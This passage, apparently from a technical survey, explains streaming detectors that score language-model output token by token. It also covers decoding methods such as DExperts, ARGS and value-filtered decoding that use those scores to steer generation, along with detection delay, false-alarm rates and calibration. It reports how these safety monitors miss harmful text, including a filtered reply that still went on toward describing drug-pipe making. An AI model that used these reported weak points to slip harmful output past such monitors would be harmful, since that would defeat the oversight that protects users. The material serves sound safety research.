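Labelling takes a lot of computation because, with eight continuations per prefix, a 500-token response needs 4,000 continuations, each followed by a classification. The continuations also come from a mixture of models, so the shares are not the value function of the model that the detector will monitor. A developer who wants a forecast could generate continuations with that model and train on the shares instead of reducing them to yes-or-no labels.

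Qwen3Guard lost little accuracy by judging text token by token. The Qwen3Guard report compares the streaming detector with a version that reads complete responses, using F1, a score that combines the share of bad responses caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On English responses, streaming lowered F1 from 83.9 to 81.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.7 to 81.8 for the 4-billion-parameter model. A bad response counts as caught wherever the detector fires in it, even if it fires too early.

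### Labels for invented entities

Some faults have a definite location in the text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They prompted models for long answers full of specifics. Claude Sonnet 4 then extracted the entities, searched the web for each one, and marked it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as invented.

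To check these labels, the team had a person search independently for evidence on 50 of them. The person agreed with 84%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The team also inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The annotation process found 80.6% of these errors, but of the unchanged entities it extracted, it wrongly marked 15.8% as invented. Facts from Wikipedia are relatively easy to verify, so the labels on real model responses may be less accurate.

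The loss has to deal with spans that are longer than the mistake they contain. In "born in 2002", the first two words may be fine and only the last digits wrong. Obeso and colleagues combine a term for tokens with a term for spans:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ wₜ BCE(yₜ, pₜ) + ω Σ BCE(yₛ, highest p in span s)

The first sum runs over all tokens and gives those inside a span ten times the weight of the rest. The second has one term per span, which is low for an invented entity if any token in the span scores high, and low for a supported entity only if every token scores low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the detector first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative one in each span.

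The results use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B on general factual questions (LongFact), medical questions that were not in the training data (HealthBench) and short trivia (TriviaQA).

| Signal | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
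|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Simple uncertainty measures are more competitive on short answers. On TriviaQA with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, next-token entropy reached 0.94, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92. The trivia test was also easier than real use, because it kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones than probes trained on long answers, so developers still need to annotate long text. Asking the model whether one of its sentences contained made-up information also worked poorly on long answers, with an AUC between 0.58 and 0.68.

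The adapters in the last row are small trainable additions to the model's weights. They improve detection but also change the text the model writes. On Llama 3.1 8B, a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model kept the average divergence below 0.005 per token and preserved most of the improvement in detection.

An AUC of 0.90 still allows many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, or about four in an answer with forty, the best probe for the 70B model finds 72% of the invented ones on LongFact. The test labels come from the same imperfect annotation process as the training labels. Some errors also involve no invented entity, such as a claim that a real senator blocked a real treaty when someone else did.

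### One label spread over many tokens

Cunningham and colleagues avoid token labels altogether. Their probe trains on one label per exchange, but the loss gives the most weight to the positions where the probe already sees the most risk:

loss = Σ wₜ BCE(y, σ(zₜ)), where wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here y is the label of the whole exchange and zₜ is the probe's logit at token t, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Consider a response with only three positions and τ = 1:

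| Position | Logit | Loss if the response is bad | Loss if it is good | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.980 |

If the response is bad, equal weights give an average loss of 1.47, mostly because the probe gave the harmless opening a low score. The softmax weights reduce the loss to 0.08, so training hardly changes those low scores. If the response is good, the high score at position 3 is a false alarm. The softmax weights then raise the loss from 1.14 to 2.99, so training corrects the false alarm more strongly.

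SingProbe, Ant Group's detector, changes one part of this method. At the beginning of training the scores are almost random, and a token with an accidentally high score could receive most of the weight. SingProbe multiplies each token's score by a factor β before computing the weights:

wₜ = exp(β pₜ/T) / Σ exp(β pⱼ/T)

In this formula, T is a constant similar to τ. When the detector gives all tokens similar scores, β is close to 0 and all weights are nearly equal. As the scores spread out, β rises to at most 1 and the weights shift towards high-scoring tokens.

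The three ways of obtaining labels differ mainly in cost and in how precisely they locate a fault.

| Source of labels | What a high score indicates | Cost of labelling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | The text is already unsafe | Many continuations for every prefix | Depends on the classifier and the judge |
| Annotated spans | The token belongs to an invented entity | A web search for each entity | Misses errors that belong to no single entity |
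| One label per response | The text resembles the worst part of a bad response | Ordinary response labels | No label shows where the fault begins |

### SingProbe as a monitor

SingProbe is a small network that reads activations from three layers of the model it monitors. For every token, it scores the intent of the user's question, the safety of the response and the risk that the response contains false information. The results below come from tests by Ant Group, which developed the detector and built one of the main benchmarks.

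That benchmark, SingStreamBench, tests whether a detector flags nothing until something harmful appears. It has 210 human-checked responses, and a larger version has 2,428. To find where a response becomes unsafe, a language model judged it after each added sentence and recorded the sentence that changed the verdict. Some responses are refusals of unsafe questions, and the detector should never flag these. Others have a harmless introduction followed by a safe or unsafe continuation, or answer several harmless questions and one unsafe one.

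Token-level AUC compares the scores of tokens before and after the start of the unsafe part. Response-level AUC uses only the highest score in each response. Ant Group trained SingProbe and three other probes on the same data and the same model, Ling-3.0-flash. It then averaged each probe's results over both versions of SingStreamBench and an older dataset, FineHarm.

| Detector | Response-level AUC | Token-level AUC |
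|---|---|---|
| Probe with equal weights | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Probe with the *Constitutional Classifiers++* loss | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Probe with Alibaba's Kelp method | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 |
| Best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.964 | 0.899 |

Weighting the tokens clearly helps, but SingProbe's adaptive weighting locates harm no better than the loss function from Cunningham and colleagues. Kelp is best at identifying bad responses but worst of the four probes at finding where they turn bad, so a response-level test alone would not have revealed its main weakness.

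SingProbe's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes almost entirely from SingStreamBench. On the 210 checked responses, SingProbe scored 0.960 and the best Qwen3Guard-Stream version scored 0.890, but on FineHarm both reached 0.955. Ant Group considers the FineHarm labels noisy, which may be true, but the difference is weak evidence until independent researchers repeat the test. The two detectors also use different models and training data, so their results don't show which kind of label is better.

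SingProbe falsely flagged 0.01% of responses to five collections of ordinary questions. These were mostly mathematics, programming, science and general instructions, and nearly every detector in the comparison did well on them. Its false-alarm rate on harmless medical or security questions could be much higher.

SingProbe adds little computation. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, responses of 1,024 tokens and up to 32 simultaneous requests, it increased the time per output token by less than 0.5%. Running it on the prompt as well increased the time to the first token by about 1% to 2%.

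Detecting false information is harder. The average AUC was 0.80 on fixed responses from six benchmarks and 0.73 on responses that Ling-3.0-flash generated for seven other datasets. Because the datasets differ, the gap does not measure how much accuracy the detector loses on a model's own text. The AUC on the model's own responses also varied widely. It was 0.86 for questions about a passage but 0.49, no better than chance, for a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

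Ant Group also tested whether SingProbe's safety score can predict unsafe text before the model writes it. It took 500 prefixes that were still safe, recorded the score at the last token, and generated eight continuations of each. An independent classifier judged 12% of the continuations unsafe. The share was about 2% for the prefixes with the lowest scores and 43% for those with the highest. The score therefore helps predict unsafe text, although most continuations were safe even in the highest group. A medical version, SingProbe-Med, uses SingProbe's signals to trigger an intervention.

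### False alarms add up over a response

A detector that checks every token has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless tokens and its errors are independent. A harmless response of 1,000 tokens then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of triggering at least one false alarm. To reduce this to 1%, the rate per token would have to be about 0.001%.

Errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated because the tokens have almost the same prefix, so false alarms tend to cluster and affect fewer responses than this calculation predicts. A developer should therefore count false alarms per response, using the same alarm rule as the final system. *NExT-Guard* (2026) evaluates streaming detectors with the most common rule, which counts a response as unsafe if the detector fires at any point.

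Requiring more evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. If errors were independent, this would lower the false-alarm rate in the example from 63% to about 0.1%, but errors cluster, so the real benefit is smaller.

Another option is a moving average of the scores:

eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) eₜ₋₁

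Here sₜ is the score of the current token and α determines how quickly the average reacts. Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 when harmful text begins, and the alarm threshold is 0.8. With α = 0.5, the average rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the alarm comes on the third token. A false spike lasting one token raises the average only to 0.5 and doesn't trigger the alarm. With α = 0.1, longer false spikes don't trigger it either, but the alarm for harmful text comes only on the sixteenth token.

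Averaging a detector's scores over a long text can hide a fault in a short passage. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found this when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones. Their probes monitor the user's input, but long responses raise the same problem. If 20 consecutive harmful tokens score 5 and the other 9,980 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for harmless text. One of their solutions averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which here is 5. A longer text has more windows and so more chances of a false alarm, so a threshold chosen on short texts may be too low for long ones.

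### Rare faults make most alarms false

Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 95% of the bad responses but raises false alarms on 1% of the good ones. Among 100,000 responses, 100 are bad and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

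AUC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how common bad responses are. Accuracy can be misleading too. When Ling-3.0-flash answered XSTest, a collection of harmless and unsafe questions, SingProbe classified 98.7% of the responses correctly but had an F1 score of only 0.54, because so few responses were unsafe. The reference labels were the majority vote of three other detectors, so some of the disagreement may come from those detectors' errors.

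A common solution is to have a second detector check whatever a lightweight one finds suspicious. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month of trials on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms led to a flag. That rate would be unacceptable if each alarm cut off a user, but here each alarm only uses some extra computing time.

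Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. They accept the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send the cases in between to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the margin of uncertainty was wide.

### Calibration and the choice of a threshold

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the prefixes with a score of 0.7 are bad. A fixed threshold works without calibration as long as bad text scores higher than good text. Reweighting multiplies each token's probability by a value based on the score, so uncalibrated scores distort the resulting probabilities.

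Training a detector on equal numbers of good and bad responses makes its scores too high for normal use, where bad responses are rarer. A score of 0.9 on such data means the odds that a response is bad are 9 to 1. If only one response in 1,000 is bad in practice, dividing those odds by 999 gives a probability of about 0.9%. This correction assumes that the good and bad responses in practice resemble those in the training data. Losses that give some tokens more weight distort the scores further. A developer can fit a correction on separate responses with a realistic share of bad ones.

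To compare detectors, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flags 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Testing such a low rate requires a lot of data, since 10,000 harmless responses would produce only about ten false alarms. The next section explains methods that choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee.

The right threshold also depends on what a false alarm costs. Obeso and colleagues measured this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Whenever any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped and declined to answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, their percentages correspond to these results per 1,000 questions:

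| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the detector | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 28% to 50%, but the system lost more than half of its correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this tradeoff impractical for users who expect helpful answers. It could still suit tasks where a wrong answer does much more damage than no answer, such as filling in a database that nobody will check.

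### Detection delay

A detector may flag an error correctly but too late. Some delay is unavoidable because a birth year isn't wrong until the model writes its last digits. Smoothing delays detection by a few more tokens, and running a second classifier takes additional time.

Measuring the delay requires a label for where the fault begins, and the measurement can only be as precise as that label. SingStreamBench marks the beginning of the first unsafe sentence. If only the last word makes the sentence unsafe, a detector that fires on that word will look a whole sentence late. Token-level AUC does not measure delay directly, because it falls whether a detector reacts too late or too early.

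A direct way to measure a detector's speed is to set the threshold first and then count the tokens between the start of the fault and the alarm in each bad response. The count should appear with the share of bad responses that never triggered an alarm, because otherwise a detector that catches only the most obvious cases will look fast.

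## Changing next-token probabilities with a detector's score

The conditioning identity gives the exact way to reweight candidate tokens, but it requires values that real detectors can only estimate. The methods in this section differ in how they estimate these values and how strongly the estimates change the token probabilities.

### Four early methods

Plug-and-play language models (PPLM; Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) change the probabilities indirectly. A classifier reads the model's activations, and the software calculates how a small change in each activation would affect the classifier's score. It then shifts the activations in the direction that improves the score and recomputes the logits. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested PPLM on only 1,000 of its 10,000 prompts because the method is so slow.

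Yang and Klein's FUDGE leaves the activations alone and applies the conditioning identity with a classifier's estimate in place of the true value.

GeDi, from Krause and colleagues, replaces the classifier with a language model that takes a class label, such as "toxic" or "non-toxic", and predicts the next token for text of that class. Suppose a prefix is equally likely to belong to either class, and the model gives a token a probability of 0.2 in non-toxic text and 0.4 in toxic text. By Bayes' rule, the prefix followed by this token has a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third, of being non-toxic. Running the model once per class gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

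DExperts uses two extra language models, an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text. It adds the difference between their logits to the base model's logits, which is equivalent to

new probability of v ∝ P(v | s) × (P⁺(v | s) / P⁻(v | s))^α

Here P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities from the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. With the probabilities from the GeDi example and α = 2, the token's weight falls to a quarter of its original value. The ratio can be unreliable for tokens that almost never occur. With the same α, a nonsense token with a base probability of 0.0001 and a ratio of 100 would have a weight of 1, as much as all the base model's probabilities combined. DExperts therefore applies top-k or top-p filtering to the base model's probabilities before it combines the three models.

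Liu and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 Large, using harmless prompts and continuations of up to 20 tokens. The table shows the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
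|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Human raters also picked DExperts' text as less toxic more often than they picked the other methods' text. The contrast between the two extra models matters, because the non-toxic expert alone still produced a toxic continuation for 46.4% of prompts. The extra models can be small and need little data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, DExperts reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. On a GPT-3 model whose provider revealed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, it lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

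### The exponential rule

Liu and colleagues chose α by trying several values and comparing toxicity with fluency. Mudgal and colleagues instead start from an explicit objective and derive the reweighting rule from it. For a prefix s, they look for the next-token distribution q that maximises

λ × Σ q(v) V(sv) − KL(q ‖ P)

The first term rewards a high average value, and the second penalises distance from the base distribution P. The constant λ sets how much distance a gain in value can justify. The solution is

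q*(v) = P(v | s) × exp(λ V(sv)) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write out the KL divergence of any distribution q from q*:

KL(q ‖ q*) = KL(q ‖ P) − λ Σ q(v) V(sv) + ln Z

Rearranged, the objective is ln Z − KL(q ‖ q*). Z does not depend on q, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals q*, so only q* maximizes the objective. In practice, the software adds λV to each logit.

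The exponential rule never gives a token zero probability. A token that is certain to lead to failure keeps a weight equal to its base probability, while a token that is certain to lead to success has its weight multiplied by exp(λ), or 7.4 for λ = 2. If the first token has a base probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, sampling with this rule still produces the first token 55% of the time, whereas conditioning on success would never produce it.

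The objective also covers only one step, because V is calculated as if the base model writes the rest of the response without intervention. Repeating the rule at every step does not generally produce the best trade-off for complete responses. When the reward is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 otherwise, the best trade-off comes from multiplying each token's probability by 1 + (exp(λ) − 1) × V(sv).

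### One step with three tokens

Suppose a model is about to answer an angry customer, and V is the probability that its reply will contain no insult. The model has three possible first words, and the most probable, "Well", usually leads to an insult. The exponential rule with λ = 2 multiplies each word's probability by exp(2V). The weights are 0.6 × exp(0.4) = 0.895 for "Well", and 0.3 × exp(1.8) = 1.815 and 0.1 × exp(1.9) = 0.669 for the other two words. The software then divides each weight by their sum to get the new probabilities.

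| First word | Base probability | Value | Multiply by value | Exponential rule, λ = 2 | Filter at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Thanks | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Average value | 0.49 | | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Multiplication and the exponential rule give nearly the same result here only because of the choice of λ. The filter removes "Well", so it gives the highest average value. It leaves "Sorry" three times as likely as "Thanks", as in the base model.

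Now suppose the detector misjudges "Sorry" and gives it a value of 0.45 instead of 0.90.

| First word | Multiply by value | Exponential rule, λ = 2 | Filter at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sorry | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Thanks | 0.27 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Average true value | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

The error moves 17% of the probability under multiplication, 22% under the exponential rule and 75% under the filter. It makes replies generated with the filter no less polite, but all of them begin with a word that the base model would choose only 10% of the time.

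An error in the other direction does more harm. If the detector gives "Well" a value of 0.55, the filter allows all three words and returns the base distribution, with an average value of 0.49. Multiplication still gives an average of 0.57, and the exponential rule gives 0.61. A smaller error, such as a value of 0.80 for "Sorry", doesn't affect the filter but lowers that word's probability under the exponential rule from 0.54 to 0.49. A filter is therefore a good choice when most values are far from the threshold and the detector's errors are small.

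### Controlled Decoding and ARGS in practice

Mudgal and colleagues tested two ways of training a scorer to estimate V. The first, based on FUDGE, samples responses from the base model and uses squared error to train the scorer to predict the final reward from every prefix, so that its score for a prefix approaches that prefix's value.

The second, CD-Q, trains each prefix's score towards the average of the scorer's own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities. This works because a prefix's value equals the weighted average value of its possible next tokens. CD-Q uses the real reward only at the end of the response. It can learn from existing responses, whatever model wrote them, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities.

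Reweighting single tokens worked well when the reward was the length of the response. At the same KL divergence from the base model, it achieved higher reward than the fine-tuning methods tested. It brought little improvement when the goal was helpful and harmless replies. On that task, both scorers gave the better of two complete responses the higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them.

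The blockwise version worked better. The base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. This substantially improved helpfulness and harmlessness, and blocks of up to 32 tokens did better than shorter ones, probably because a longer block gives the scorer more evidence. The blockwise version still did not match best-of-K, which generates K complete responses and keeps the best. With length as the reward, however, six continuations per block did as well as 50 complete responses.

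The CD-Q scorer also worked on other PaLM 2 models without retraining, probably because they continue text in similar ways.

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, skip the estimate of future success and use an ordinary reward model. At each step, ARGS takes the k most probable tokens and computes

score(v) = base model's output for v + w × reward(sv)

It then chooses the token with the highest score or samples according to the scores. Khanov and colleagues do not specify whether the first term is a logit or a probability, but *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats it as a logit. If it is a logit, sampling at temperature 1 applies the exponential rule to k candidates, with the reward in place of V.

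Adding the reward to a token's probability can lead to a different choice of token than adding it to the token's logit. In the customer example where "Sorry" is misjudged, with w = 1 and the estimated values as rewards, greedy selection picks "Thanks" if the software adds the rewards to the probabilities and "Well" if it adds them to the logits.

With a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, ten candidates and w = 1.5, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding. This is weak evidence of better replies, because the same reward model guided the generation and scored the results. In a separate check on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated ARGS's response as better or equally good in 64.3% of cases.

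Increasing w raised the reward model's score up to a point, after which the score fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours tokens that look good immediately but lead to a worse response. This may be partly because the reward model was trained on pairs of complete responses but here has to score unfinished ones.

### Value-filtered decoding

Reweighting rules change the probabilities at almost every step, even when the reply would have been fine. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, developed a filter that acts only when a token's value falls below a threshold c:

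new probability of v = P(v | s) / Z if V(sv) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. Among all distributions that exclude the low-value tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base distribution.

With exact values, the filter cannot make responses less safe on average. A prefix's value is the average of its next tokens' values. If the prefix's value is at least c, every removed token has a value below that average, so removing it raises the average. If the prefix's value is below c, every remaining token has a value above the prefix's. The same argument applies at each later step, so later filtering cannot undo the gain.

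The filter needs at least one token that passes. After the first token, one always exists, because a prefix with a value of at least c must have a continuation whose value is at least as high. But every first token can fail if the prompt is likely to produce an unsafe response whatever the model writes first.

Einbinder and colleagues conclude that every prefix the filter reaches has a probability of at least c of ending safely. Their definitions imply the stronger result that all finished responses would be safe if the values were exact. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so any threshold above zero would block the last token of every unsafe response. The threshold would only determine how early the filter intervened. Unsafe responses that get through a real filter therefore come from errors in the estimated values or shortcuts in the sampling.

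### How often the filter disturbs safe responses

An intervention is unnecessary when the filter rejects a token in a response that would have ended safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of safe responses this affects, again for exact values, and a simple count gives the same limit.

Suppose the base model writes 1,000 responses, of which 900 are safe, and the threshold is 0.1. When a response's value falls below 0.1, it has less than a 10% chance of ending safely, so on average these responses include at least nine unsafe ones for every safe one. There are only 100 unsafe responses, so the filter can disturb at most 11 safe ones, or 1.2% of the 900. At a threshold of 0.5, the ratio is one to one, and the filter may disturb up to 100 safe responses, or 11%.

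If p is the share of responses that are safe, the general limit is

share of safe responses disturbed ≤ c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

The published proof uses the ratio of the current odds that a response will end unsafely, (1 − V) / V, to the starting odds. Among safe responses, this ratio starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches x is therefore at most 1/x. If V falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so the probability of such a fall among safe responses is at most 1/81, again about 1.2%.

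The limit is useful only if most responses are safe to begin with. If half are unsafe, a threshold of 0.5 gives a limit of 100%, which rules nothing out.

### Restoring control with learned values

The guarantee fails for a learned detector if its scores are not calibrated. If the detector gives harmless chemistry answers a score of 0.05, the filter will disturb all of them. Einbinder and colleagues' probe separated safe from unsafe responses well, with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.96, but its scores differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points. Part of the error probably comes from the training loss, which gave unsafe examples more weight because they were rare.

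Conformal calibration solves this by choosing the threshold from examples instead of relying on the meaning of the scores. The developer first decides what share of safe responses the filter may disturb, called α. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Generate responses with the base model and keep the n that are safe.
2. Record the lowest score that each of these responses reaches at any token.
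3. Choose the highest threshold that leaves at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of these lowest scores below it, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

For one dataset, about 860 of 1,000 calibration responses were safe. With α = 5%, the threshold may exceed the lowest score in at most 42 of them. The lowest score of a new safe response from the same source is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs, so the filter has at most a 5% chance of interfering with that response.

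This holds even if the detector's scores are random. A poor detector leads to a low threshold or to interventions in the wrong responses, so α limits the harm done to safe responses but does not guarantee any gain in safety.

The guarantee also requires the prompts, the model and the sampling settings to match those used for calibration. It applies to the average over all safe responses, so the filter could still disturb every safe response on a rare topic. A response counts as disturbed whether one word changes or all of it does.

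### What the experiments found

Einbinder and colleagues used three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of prompts, many of them requests for harmful content. They trained the probe on 5,000 prompts with 16 to 24 responses each, labelled by Llama 3.1 8B. During generation, the software draws one token and accepts it if its score reaches the threshold. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the highest-scoring one.

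The rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed α, as the theory predicts. The table shows results on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. Without the filter, about 84% of responses were harmless. The standard errors are about 1 to 3 percentage points for harmlessness and 3.5 for helpfulness.

| Permitted share of safe responses disturbed (α) | Responses left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
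|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 69 |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 62 |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57 |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 45 |

Setting α to 5%, which best protects safe responses, produced no visible gain in safety. On BeaverTails, another dataset, even α = 25% did not help. Safety clearly improved only at settings that allowed the method to disturb between a quarter and nearly half of all safe responses.

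The detector was probably not the main problem at α = 5%. The filter changed 17% of responses, and safe responses can account for at most about 4 of those 17 percentage points. If the figures in the table come from comparable responses, the filter intervened in most of the unsafe responses but did not make them safe. With a low threshold, the filter lets a response continue until it is almost certain to end badly, then accepts any token that is even slightly better.

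The filter's effect varied between two of the printed examples, both with α = 5%. When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the filter steered the reply towards jewellery appraisal. When another asked how to make a pipe for smoking crack cocaine, the unfiltered reply discouraged drug use, but the filtered one went on to describe how people make such pipes.

The measurements have weaknesses too. Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the filter may have learned that model's errors. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 91% of 280 examples. Instructions for a crime score as helpful and refusals as unhelpful, so some of the fall in helpfulness is what a safety filter should cause.

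Einbinder and colleagues also compared the filter with Controlled Decoding, ARGS and a rejection-sampling method called CARDS, all using the same value estimates. The filter's responses were by far the most similar to the base model's, while the other methods changed every response. The filter's advantage in helpfulness is less certain. In the first version of the paper, which tested one model, they claimed that the filter had the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness at every setting. In the later version, which covers three models, they describe its trade-off as comparable to that of the other methods and sometimes better. Their ARGS baseline adds the value to the token's probability, so it may not reflect how ARGS performs when the value is added to the logits.

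A further test added random noise to the value estimates. The filter produced a larger share of harmless responses than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but this does not show that the filter is less sensitive to noise. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, noise as large as the scores' normal variation reduced the filter's share from 93.5% to 85.0%, while Controlled Decoding's share rose from 79.5% to 82.5%. Noise had little effect on Controlled Decoding because the test ran it with λ = 0.2, a setting at which even exact values change a token's relative weight by at most 22%.

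According to Einbinder and colleagues' theory, if no estimate is off by more than 0.1, errors can move at most 10% of the probability under the exponential rule with λ = 2, and they can affect the filter only if some token's value is within 0.1 of the threshold.

### An exact number checker and a learned detector

*LettucePrevent* (Beccard, 2026) uses the same kind of intervention against invented facts. The model must summarise or answer questions about a supplied text without adding anything the text does not support. At each step, a detector examines the most probable tokens, and the software sharply lowers the logits of those the detector flags.

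Beccard compared two detectors. The number checker has no trained parameters and flags any number written in digits that does not appear in the source. The learned detector is a language model with 68 million parameters that looks for unsupported claims of any kind. It reads only from left to right, so a token's score does not depend on later tokens, and one pass over a complete answer trains it on every prefix. The table shows the change in errors and generation time compared with no intervention.

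| Model | Number checker: invented numbers | Number checker: time | Learned detector: unsupported passages | Learned detector: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | −66% | +5% | −4%, not significant | +102% |
| Mistral 7B | −86% | +9% | +2%, not significant | +144% |
| Llama 2 7B | −65% | +6% | −27% | +742% |

The number checker worked on all three models and took little time. It reduced invented numbers by between 52% and 65%, counting those written as words, which it does not check. More than 20 invented numbers in digits remained for each model, although the rule should forbid all of them. Beccard suspects that the cause is beam search, which develops several versions of the text in parallel and can bring back a token whose probability the penalty had lowered.

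The rule checks only whether a number appears in the source. If the source gives revenues of 2,400 million and 3,100 million, the checker will block the correct difference of 700 million. It will also allow an answer that assigns 2,400 million to the wrong year. The rule is therefore suited to copying figures from a document but not to calculating with them.

The learned detector was weak, with an F1 of 0.39. It found at most 44% of the unsupported tokens, and its false alarms pushed the model towards words it would not otherwise have produced. The labels came from completed answers, so some tokens may have counted as unsupported only because of what followed them.

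Beccard attributes the difference between models to tokenization. He trained the detector on text split by Llama 3.1's tokenizer and reports that only Llama 2's token boundaries matched. A detector trained on text in which a number or name is always one token may misjudge a prefix that ends partway through it.

This explanation is plausible, but the test does not separate it from other possible causes. Llama 2 has its own vocabulary, about a quarter the size of Llama 3.1's, so the match can only be partial. The detector also checked every step for Llama 2, but for the other two models it skipped steps where one token had a high probability. A fair test would use the same settings for all models and retrain the detector for each tokenizer.

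### The cost of scoring candidates

A detector that only monitors a 500-token response produces 500 scores. Scoring ten candidates at every step takes 5,000, and scoring 40 takes 20,000. With Llama 3.1's full vocabulary, it would take 64 million. The methods reduce this work in different ways:

| Method | Extra computation per token |
|---|---|
| PPLM | Gradient updates to the activations, then new logits |
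| GeDi | One pass of a language model for each class |
| DExperts | One pass each of the expert and the anti-expert |
| Controlled Decoding, single tokens | One pass of a scorer that rates every token together |
| ARGS | One reward-model score for each of k candidates |
| Value-filtered decoding | One score if the first candidate passes, otherwise up to 40 |
| LettucePrevent | Detector scores for the leading candidates, unless the step is skipped |

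ARGS can reuse its calculations for the earlier text, so the reward model processes only one more token for each new candidate. Total computation still grows in proportion to k, the number of candidates. Khanov and colleagues found little difference in quality between 10 and 40 candidates, which suggests that a small k is often enough. However, if every good continuation lies outside the k candidates, reweighting cannot select one.

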